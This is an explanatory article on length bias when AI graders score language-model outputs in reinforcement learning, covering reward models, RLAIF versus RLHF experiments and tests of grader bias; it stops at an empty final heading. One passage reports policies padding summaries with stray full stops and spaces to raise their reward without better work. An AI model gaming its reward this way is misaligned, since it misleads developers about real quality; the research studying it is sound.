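# Length bias in AI-graded reinforcement learning of language models

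## How AI grading trains a language model, and what length bias is

Length bias is the extra score a grader gives a longer text over a shorter one of equal quality. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of their training now relies on scores. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an update rule makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If the scores favour length, training pushes the model to write longer answers.

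In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came first, the scores come from people or from a model fitted to people's choices. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), they come from a second language model, the *AI grader*. In *Lecture 7* of a course on these methods, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, and says AI feedback has become the default. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Bias in the AI labels is a problem when it concerns length, because a model can learn an error that always points the same way, whereas random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons.

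### The three training stages

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI carried out the whole procedure on a small task, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has already learned to predict the next token across a large body of text and train it further on examples of the task. Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to minimize the effect of length on judgements of quality. The resulting model, called the *supervised baseline* or SFT model, imitates poor examples as well as good ones, because the training rewards similarity to human text regardless of its quality.

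The second stage turns judgements into a number. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is a *preference label*. The OpenAI team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons, all made by people. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the supervised baseline with a new final layer that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

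$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The left side is the predicted probability that $y_w$ wins. The score of an answer $y$ is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point gives the leader 73 percent, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

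$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\, D} \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $|D|$ is the number of comparisons, and $P$ is the probability from the formula above. The loss is large for comparisons where the losing answer has the higher score. A label records which answer won but not why, so in the reward model's training data, accuracy, coverage, tone and length are all just features that correlate with winning.

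In the third stage the supervised baseline becomes the starting point of the *policy*, the model under training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update rule adjusts the policy's probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used rule that moves in small steps. The score arrives once, for the answer as a whole. The full reward also contains a charge for moving away from the baseline:

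$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the supervised baseline. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the baseline, the penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. It is called the *KL penalty* because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training maximizes the average of $R$.

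The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second purpose proved important when the OpenAI team gradually weakened the penalty. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

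Neither formula has a term for length. The penalty is for improbable text, so a long answer made of ordinary sentences can receive only a small penalty. If the reward rises with length, training therefore pushes the policy toward longer answers unless something else prevents it.

### Where an AI grader comes in

The most direct substitution is to have an AI grader do the labelling in the second stage. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but took all labels for harmlessness from a language model, which judged each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The rest of the pipeline was the same as in RLHF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of the two methods at Google, used the probabilities that the grader gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as names for the better answer. This yields a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4,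 instead of a single verdict. The researchers also showed the grader every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because graders tend to favour one position. Length bias has no equally simple remedy, because changing the length of an answer means rewriting it.

A grader can also score answers during the third stage, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues asked theirs to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and computed

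$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

where $P(i \mid y,x)$ is the probability that the grader gives to the rating $i$. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward. Their motive was that a reward model goes stale: it trains on answers from the early policy, and the policy then moves on. The price of the shortcut is that any length bias in the grader enters the reward directly.

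Direct grading can also work by comparison. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a grader that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. The model's developers built a length penalty into the grader's confidence score, and report that this suppressed excessive growth in answer length during training. Others address length bias in the grader's instructions. A grading prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the line "Avoid position bias and length bias." This shows that the designers were worried about these biases, but it is not evidence that a grader can follow the instruction.

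The remaining use is the *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or for many. Lambert's lecture gives a shortened example for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One criterion is that the answer includes exactly five artifacts, which a grader can check by counting. Another is that the language is engaging, which leaves a good deal to taste. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI grader check each criterion separately and combined the results as

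$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ equals 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, methods that turn a rubric into a single score typically optimize it with the same KL penalty as before, so the third stage carries over almost unchanged.

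Suppose a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 as in Gunjal and colleagues' work. An answer that meets the first two scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. Adding a sentence that meets the third raises the score to 1. If the grader checks each criterion accurately, padding doesn't raise the score, and it lowers the score only if a criterion asks for brevity. In a second version of the method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The rating then depends again on a general impression of the answer, which length can influence more easily than a yes-or-no check.

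### Length bias and length drift

*Length drift* is the change in average output length from the supervised baseline to the trained policy, and it can be measured simply by counting. Length bias is a property of a grader or a reward model. It is much harder to detect, because one has to vary the length while holding quality equal.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the longer summary is better. A young person on Reddit has bought a used computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000 without telling their mother. She now wants the computer returned, and the poster asks which of them is right. The supervised baseline's summary mentions only the purchase, the anger and the demand. The summary from the policy trained on human labels is about twice as long and adds both prices, the mother's rule about purchases above 2,000 kroner, and the poster's question. A reader would need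 most of those details to give advice, so even a grader without length bias should prefer the longer summary.

In the same experiments, policies trained on either human or AI labels often padded the ends of their summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking, meaning that the policy had found a way to raise its score without doing the task better, and they used a program to remove the symbols before people judged the summaries. An average character count does not distinguish this padding from details such as the price of the monitor.

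Drift can have other causes. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier researchers had noticed the growth in length and largely dismissed it as a by-product of PPO, which would make the update rule the cause rather than the grader. A grader can also be biased without causing drift, because a hard limit on length or a heavy KL penalty can keep the policy from drifting even while the grader gives too much credit for every extra line.

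The definition's condition of "quality held equal" is difficult to meet because length and quality are not independent. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes splitting quality into desirability, which includes trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. It measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of information in the answer given the question. On this view, a grader that prefers the fuller summary of the computer quarrel may be responding to information. The split handles repetition well, because a repeated sentence adds characters but almost no information. It seems less suited to true but unwanted detail, which does add information. How much detail is too much depends on the task, and Stiennon and colleagues note that the task of summarizing leaves the right length open, among other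 things.

They had already met the problem in their own 2020 project, in which people did all the labelling. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised baselines, as Google's policies later did under AI labels. On news articles, which neither model had been fine-tuned to summarize, the 6.7-billion-parameter baseline averaged 127 characters and the trained policy averaged 175. Length was a possible explanation for the trained policies' success, so the team tried to remove its effect. Success is usually measured by the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred to another's. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of a comparison from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives a *length-adjusted win rate*, which estimates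 the win rate if both summaries were equally long.

After the adjustment for length, the preference for the trained policies' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percent, and people still chose the larger policy's summaries about 65 percent of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised baseline. At most part of that third is bias. The policies had improved most in coverage, and covering more of a post takes more words, so adjusting for length also removes some of the benefit of better coverage. On the news articles, the summaries even appeared to be still too short, judging by the labellers' ratings.

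Tests of the reward model itself gave better evidence of bias. The team had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 89.2 percent of the time, and people preferred it 88.6 percent of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it about 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0 percent of the time (the paper's main text gives 62.6). A cruder test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher in only 58.4 percent of cases, compared with 84.6 percent for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

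## Google's comparison of AI-labelled and human-labelled training

OpenAI's policies wrote longer summaries after training on human labels, so length drift can arise without an AI grader. An AI grader might still make it worse. Testing this requires two policies trained in the same way on the same material, one with human labels and one with AI labels. Lee and colleagues at Google trained such pairs for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* to find out whether AI labels could replace human ones. They report the lengths in an appendix, as part of a check on the main result.

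### The set-up

All the models came from PaLM 2, a family of language models that Google released in 2023. The policies and reward models started from a small version called Extra-Small, and the AI grader was a much bigger version called Large. The researchers trained models for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summarization they used Reddit posts and about 92,000 comparisons from OpenAI's project. For dialogue they used two Anthropic datasets, each with more than 40,000 examples in which a person had chosen the more helpful, or the safer, of two replies. The grader labelled the same pairs that people had labelled, so on each task the two reward models trained on the same answers, one with AI labels and the other with human labels. On summarization they also had slightly different starting points. The reward model for AI labels began as a copy of the supervised baseline,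 and the one for human labels began as plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

The grading prompt for summaries explained four criteria (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality) and then gave the post and the two candidates. The grader wrote out its reasons, and the researchers added these to the prompt before reading off its choice. If the researchers had not averaged over both orders, position would have decided many labels. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in both orders in 18 percent of pairs, nearly always the first, and Extra-Small did so in 56 percent, nearly always the second. The prompt for helpful dialogue asked the grader to discuss helpfulness and honesty before choosing. The prompt for harmless dialogue gave two worked examples and asked which reply was more harmful.

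With the best prompt for each task, the grader agreed with the human label on 78 percent of summary pairs, 69 percent of helpful-dialogue pairs and 72 percent of harmless-dialogue pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78 percent with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among people on OpenAI's data. This comparison makes the grader look a little better than it was, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

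Both kinds of policy then went through the same reinforcement learning. The update rule was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO. It adjusts an answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the reward predicted by a second model. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.05.

For summarization and helpful dialogue, human raters ranked several policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties, and the researchers turned the rankings into win rates. In harmless dialogue, many answers were equally safe, so raters marked each one separately as harmless or harmful. Three people rated every item, for about 18,000 ratings in all. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was between 0.6 and 0.7.

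### Longer summaries under both kinds of label

Raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71 percent of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73 percent of the time. When they compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each half the time. In helpful dialogue, RLAIF beat the baseline 63 percent of the time and RLHF beat it 64 percent of the time. RLAIF beat RLHF in 52 percent of comparisons, which is not significantly different from a tie. In harmless dialogue, raters marked 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's answers as harmless, against 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, cites the study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on such tasks and scale much more cheaply.

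Both policies also wrote longer summaries than the baseline. The summaries shown to the raters averaged 132 characters for the baseline, 164 for the RLAIF policy and 161 for the RLHF policy, increases of about 24 percent with AI labels and 22 percent with human labels.

Lee and colleagues give no error bars for these averages. As a rough guide, the policies in OpenAI's earlier work wrote summaries of news articles whose lengths had standard deviations of about 30 characters. If Google's summaries varied as much, and raters saw 400 from each policy, each average would have a standard error of 1.5 characters. Sampling error could then easily explain a gap of three characters, but would be far too small to explain growth of around 30. Each average also comes from a single checkpoint, a version of the policy saved at one point in training, and another training run might give an average a few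 characters higher or lower.

The paper gives average lengths only for summarization, so the comparison of 24 with 22 percent covers only that task. For the other tasks, it reports only that trained policies tend to write longer responses than the baseline. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same PaLM 2 models, plots the answer lengths of all three kinds of policy on helpful dialogue but gives no averages.

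The extra text in the sample outputs was of mixed value. In the quarrel over the used computer, the RLAIF summary added that the poster had paid partly with a family card and that the mother feared being cheated, but it gave the computer's price as 7,000 kroner, which was the price of the computer and the monitor together. One RLHF summary gave the poster's age as 20, which the post did not mention. Several RLAIF summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the posts contained no such question. Lee and colleagues had annotators compare the two policies on 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference.

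### The adjustment for length

To estimate what the win rates would be at equal length, the researchers used a simplified form of OpenAI's method. For a comparison between policies A and B, they took the pairs of answers that people had judged and recorded the ratio of the two lengths in characters and whether the rater preferred A's answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that converts the ratio into a probability:

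$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid \rho) = \sigma(a + b\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{length of A's answer}}{\text{length of B's answer}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted values that make the recorded preferences most probable. A positive $b$ means that A wins more often when its answer is longer. The length-adjusted win rate is the curve's value at $\rho = 1$, which is $\sigma(a+b)$.

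The ratio of the RLAIF policy's average summary length to the baseline's is 164/132, or 1.24. If the curve passes through 71 percent at that ratio and through the adjusted figure, 59 percent, at a ratio of 1, a summary 10 percent longer than its rival would win about 64 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because it uses a ratio of averages rather than an average of ratios, but it shows that small differences in length went with large differences in preference.

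The table gives every adjusted win rate in the paper. The last column, calculated from the rounded figures, shows how much of the lead over 50 percent remains after the adjustment.

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | Share of lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarization** | | | |
| RLAIF vs. baseline | 71% | 59% | 43% |
| RLHF vs. baseline | 73% | 61% | 48% |
| RLAIF vs. RLHF | 50% | 47% | no lead |
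| RLAIF with Extra-Small as grader vs. baseline | 68% | 59% | 50% |
| Direct scoring by Extra-Small vs. baseline | 74% | 65% | 63% |
| Direct scoring vs. RLAIF, both with Extra-Small | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| RLAIF, basic grading prompt vs. baseline | 63% | 59% | 69% |
| RLAIF, detailed grading prompt vs. baseline | 67% | 63% | 76% |
| Detailed vs. basic grading prompt | 59% | 55% | 56% |
| Human and AI labels combined vs. baseline | 71% | 61% | 52% |
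| RLHF vs. baseline, in the experiment on combined labels | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| Combined labels vs. RLHF | 48% | 46% | no lead |
| **Helpful dialogue** | | | |
| RLAIF vs. baseline | 63% | 61% | 85% |
| RLHF vs. baseline | 64% | 61% | 79% |
| RLAIF vs. RLHF | 52% | 50% | none |

In the main summarization experiment, adjusting for length removes 12 points from the RLAIF policy's lead and 12 from the RLHF policy's, more than half of each. The two kinds of label therefore remain about equally good. Some of the removed points probably reflect better coverage, which needs more words.

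Length matters much less in helpful dialogue, where adjusting for it lowers the results by two or three points. This may be because the answers hardly grew or because raters hardly cared about length. Average lengths would help to show which.

Harmless dialogue has no pairs to compare, so the researchers estimated each policy's harmless rate at the baseline's average length. This adjustment raised RLHF's rate from 76 to 78 percent and RLAIF's from 88 to 91, while the baseline stayed at 64, so length does not explain the gains in harmlessness. If the trained policies wrote longer answers on this task too, longer answers must have been slightly more likely to count as harmful.

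Direct scoring, which uses the grader's rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, did well even after the adjustment. The fairest comparison is with the RLAIF policy whose labels also came from Extra-Small, because the two differ only in whether a reward model is trained on the grader's labels. The adjustment lowers each policy's win rate against the baseline by nine points, so direct scoring keeps its six-point lead over the RLAIF policy. Lee and colleagues suspect that direct scoring does better because no information is lost in training a reward model to copy the grader's preferences, and because there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. In helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the baseline 66 percent of the time, with the same checkpoint used as grader and starting policy. The paper has no adjusted figure for that result.

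### Weak points in the adjusted figures

Two of the comparisons in the table were nearly repeated, with different results. The main RLAIF policy and the one in the experiment on grading prompts both learned from labels produced with the detailed prompt. One policy's win rate against the baseline falls from 71 to 59 percent after adjustment for length, while the other's falls only from 67 to 63. The RLHF win rate falls from 73 to 61 percent in one evaluation and from 74 to 67 in another. The share of the lead over 50 percent that remains after adjustment therefore ranges from 43 to 76 percent for RLAIF and from 48 to 71 percent for RLHF, so no single value is reliable. In every version, the trained policies still beat the baseline at equal length, with win rates at least nine points above 50 percent.

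Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect, because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. Using a plain ratio adds a small problem. An answer twice as long as the other has a ratio of 2 and one half as long has a ratio of 0.5, so the first is twice as far from 1 as the second, and the adjusted result can depend on which policy is called A. OpenAI's version used the logarithm of the ratio, which puts the two cases equally far from equal length. Neither version accounts for the change in length caused by training itself.

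Other researchers have adjusted for length in different ways. Guo and colleagues sorted summaries into six groups by length and compared people's quality scores within each group, which doesn't require assuming the shape of a curve. They did this because their method, in which the grader labels new pairs of answers throughout training, produced significantly longer responses than the alternatives. Its summaries still scored higher than the alternatives' summaries of similar length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model to jointly estimate the strength of all the competing models and the effect of relative length, instead of fitting a separate curve for each pair of models.

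Lee and colleagues think a better solution would be to add a term to the training objective that makes all the policies write summaries of similar length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on a language model, describes a similar approach. The developers used reinforcement learning with an AI grader that compared answers to the same prompt in both orders. Length rose rapidly when the grader's score was the only reward. The developers then added a bonus for answers shorter than others to the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30 percent without a loss of accuracy.

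The researchers stripped padding from the ends of the summaries before raters saw them, and the averages of 164 and 161 characters exclude it. The raw outputs must have been longer, so the figures of 24 and 22 percent understate the drift in length.

The choice of checkpoints matters more for the comparison between labels. For each policy, the researchers picked four checkpoints with high rewards, used a language model to judge their summaries against the baseline's, read about a dozen examples themselves, and kept the checkpoint that did best overall. If the language model tended to rate longer summaries higher, this step favoured checkpoints that produced longer ones. The researchers selected RLHF checkpoints the same way, so the human-labelled side of the experiment also involved some AI grading. The effect was probably modest, since there were only four candidates per policy.

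Lee and colleagues report that they also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but set it aside because neither RLHF nor RLAIF showed meaningful gains over the baseline after the correction for length. The published tasks are therefore ones on which the gains survived the correction, and a reader who sees only the table will think that length-adjusted gains are more dependable than they were.

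### Why human and AI labels led to similar growth

If a developer's summaries grow by a quarter under AI labels, on this evidence human labels would probably have made them grow nearly as much, so the developer cannot attribute the growth to the AI grader. The grader and the human labellers may have shared a bias towards length, or both may have rewarded summaries for covering more.

The AI and human labels covered the same pairs and agreed on most of them. The human labels already slightly favoured longer answers, in both OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogue data, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The labelling instructions were also similar. The AI grader's four criteria included coverage but not brevity, and OpenAI's guidance to its labellers ranked conciseness fifth of six qualities, with more weight on those near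 the top.

A slight preference for length in the labels can be enough to make a model's answers noticeably longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that an AI annotator that chose the longer answer would match 57.1 percent of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, compared with 50 percent by chance. According to the paper, RLHF greatly amplifies such a skew. If so, two sets of labels with similar small skews could both make answers more than 20 percent longer.

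Part of the similarity in length may come from the shared training setup rather than the labels. Both policies started from the same baseline, which had learned from summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and both trained with the same update rule and KL penalty. Any of these could have kept their summaries to about the same length, even if one reward model's scores rose more steeply with length than the other's. Separating these explanations would require knowing how steeply each model's scores rose and how often the AI and human labellers each chose the longer summary.

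In other experiments, the source of the labels did affect answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with labels from a rule that always chose the larger model's answer. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the one trained on the rule's labels. It was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

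AI labels can also make answers shorter. When Guo and colleagues told their grader to prefer helpful and short answers in dialogue, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90. Changing "short" to "very short" reduced it to about 40. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26, though even the shortest answers scored slightly above the baseline's 3.19.

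AI grading can shorten a model's answers even when nobody asks for brevity. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a project to make a model's writing sound more like speech. The shorter answer won in 68 percent of the pairs on which the AI grader's verdicts agreed. DPO on these labels shortened the model's answers so much that the researchers rejected the model before any human evaluation. They then trained on pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than 30 characters, but the model's answers still shrank, to 170 characters, because the colloquial style that the grader preferred tends to be brief.

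## Whether AI graders prefer longer text

Lee and colleagues' experiment did not establish whether the AI labels had a length bias of their own. Other researchers have tested graders directly by showing them texts of different lengths and counting their verdicts. The results depend on the grader and on what the extra words contain.

The first reports that AI graders prefer longer text date from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this *verbosity bias*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A grader failed if it judged the answer with both lists to be better. All the graders failed at times, but GPT-4 failed much less often than the others. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias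 in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

### Summaries with and without a word budget

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary text rather than deliberately padded text. Four language models each summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four graders (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per grader. The longer summary won about 74 percent of decided pairs, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

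That figure reflects content as well as length. The target was a tenth of the article's length, but the prompt set it only as a maximum, and first drafts tended to fall short. The median draft from GPT-OSS-120b had 93 percent of the target length, and the medians for Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5-Air were 91, 77 and 23 percent. GLM-4.5-Air was in three of the six pairings, so in half of the comparisons one summary typically had less than a quarter of its permitted words. A summary that short has to leave out things that the other includes, so a grader could prefer the longer one for its content alone.

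The researchers then enforced the budget with a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine. A program counts the words in a draft and accepts it if the count is within 10 percent of the target. If not, the program gives the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model rewrites the summary. After five failed drafts, the loop starts a new conversation and states a limit of 80 percent of the target to discourage overshooting. Later restarts state 60 percent, but the program still checks drafts against the true target. After 100 drafts, the loop stops and keeps the closest one. This happened for 4 of the 800 summaries.

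Under the budget, the longer summary won about 57 percent of decided pairs, and the winners were only about one word longer on average. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the loop removed most of the effect of verbosity. But the loop must have removed differences in content too, because it suggests that a model with a short draft use the spare words for "more important details". The short summaries gained facts as well as words, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 17-point drop came from each.

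The remaining preference is just as hard to interpret. Two accepted summaries can still differ by up to a fifth of the target length, and the longer one may again contain more information. No people judged the summaries, so it is unknown how often human readers would have chosen the longer one.

### Padded and truncated answers

To measure bias more directly, one can lengthen an answer without improving it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers to 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and then expand them without new factual content. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. Since the two versions were meant to be equally good, the right verdict was a tie. Soumik summarized each grader's verdicts in a signed score:

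$$b = P(\text{longer preferred}) - P(\text{shorter preferred})$$

Scores range from +1, for a grader that always chooses the longer answer, to −1, for one that always chooses the shorter. Ties count for neither side, so a score of 0 can mean that the grader called every pair a tie or that it chose longer and shorter answers equally often.

In another 25 pairs, the longer answer was better. Soumik took thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40 percent of the text. A grader that gives padded answers low scores may recognize filler, or it may just prefer short answers. These *truncation pairs* help distinguish the two, because a grader that just prefers short answers would choose the truncated version. They can't identify a grader that just prefers long answers, because it would get all of them right.

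The table shows results for two prompts. The basic prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. The combined prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on a rubric. Soumik ran the combined prompt with the two answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

| Grader | Padding score, basic prompt | Padding score, combined prompt | Complete answer preferred to truncated one, basic prompt |
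|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, out of 50. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o in two more, but differences that small could easily be chance. Claude and GPT-4o nearly always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, so their low padding scores don't come from a general preference for shorter answers.

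The paper also lists as a main claim that all five graders had negative scores on the padded answers. This contradicts the table, which is more reliable because its scores come from a corrected analysis that checks which text was actually longer. An earlier analysis had confused an answer's position with its length. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the longer answer was in the second position because the model's attempt to expand the original had made it shorter. These pairs make the test slightly less clear, since the longer text in them was not the padded one.

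Four of the five graders favoured length more with the more careful, combined prompt, and GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.28. Soumik's rubric asked about completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity, which may have helped the longer answers. The rubric can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o already reached +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning and no rubric. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58 to 69.5 percent on a separate set of 400 comparisons, so a developer who chose prompts by their agreement with people could end up with a grader that favours length more.

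No one checked whether people would rate the padded pairs as ties. A 64-word answer to a mathematics question may be too terse, and a fuller explanation can help a reader without adding facts, so part of a positive score may be justified.

Saito and colleagues avoid this problem by taking human choices as the standard. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI graders, uses the same standard. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Llama's result fits its high score in Soumik's test. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer responses about 2 points less than people did. But this standard hides any length bias that people have. When people judged Hindi responses for relevance, they preferred the longer one 85.6 percent of the time, and a grader that did the same would appear unbiased.

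### Position and formatting

A preference for one position can look like a preference for length. In Soumik's padded pairs, the longer answer came first 34 times out of 50, so a grader that always chose the first answer would score +0.36, almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule this out, Soumik showed the graders pairs of identical answers and found position scores of at most 0.04.

This check is weaker than it seems. Zheng and colleagues had found that graders always declared a tie between identical answers, but a grader can do that and still rely on position when two different answers are close in quality. The results with the combined prompt are better evidence because a verdict that depended on order became a tie. Llama and both Gemini models still favoured the longer answers by a wide margin.

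Zarei and colleagues gave graders pairs of different summaries, equalized in length, and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. The graders mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary in first position both times for 52 percent of pairs, and the one in second position both times for 1 percent. When the article came last, it more often favoured the second summary. Judging every pair in both orders keeps this position bias from helping the longer text, but the bias still pulls the longer text's share of verdicts toward 50 percent, because a grader that picks the same position both times gives each summary one vote.

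In the plain comparison, letting graders declare a tie increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight combinations of grader and layout. When graders judged each criterion separately, the tie option worked much better when combined with a written assessment of each summary beforehand. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent.

Formatting has to be tested separately from length because long answers often have headings and bullet points that short ones lack. Soumik gave the graders the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type, and showed them each pair in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs and chose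 markdown 57 percent of the time. On those pairs, every grader except GPT-4o chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4 thus had no clear preference for length under the basic prompt but a strong one for markdown. Longer answers ordinarily also have more headings and lists, so its choices between them could look like length bias. An adjustment for length would then correct for the wrong feature, and a policy trained on its verdicts might learn to add bullet points rather than write longer answers.

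### Graders released in 2026

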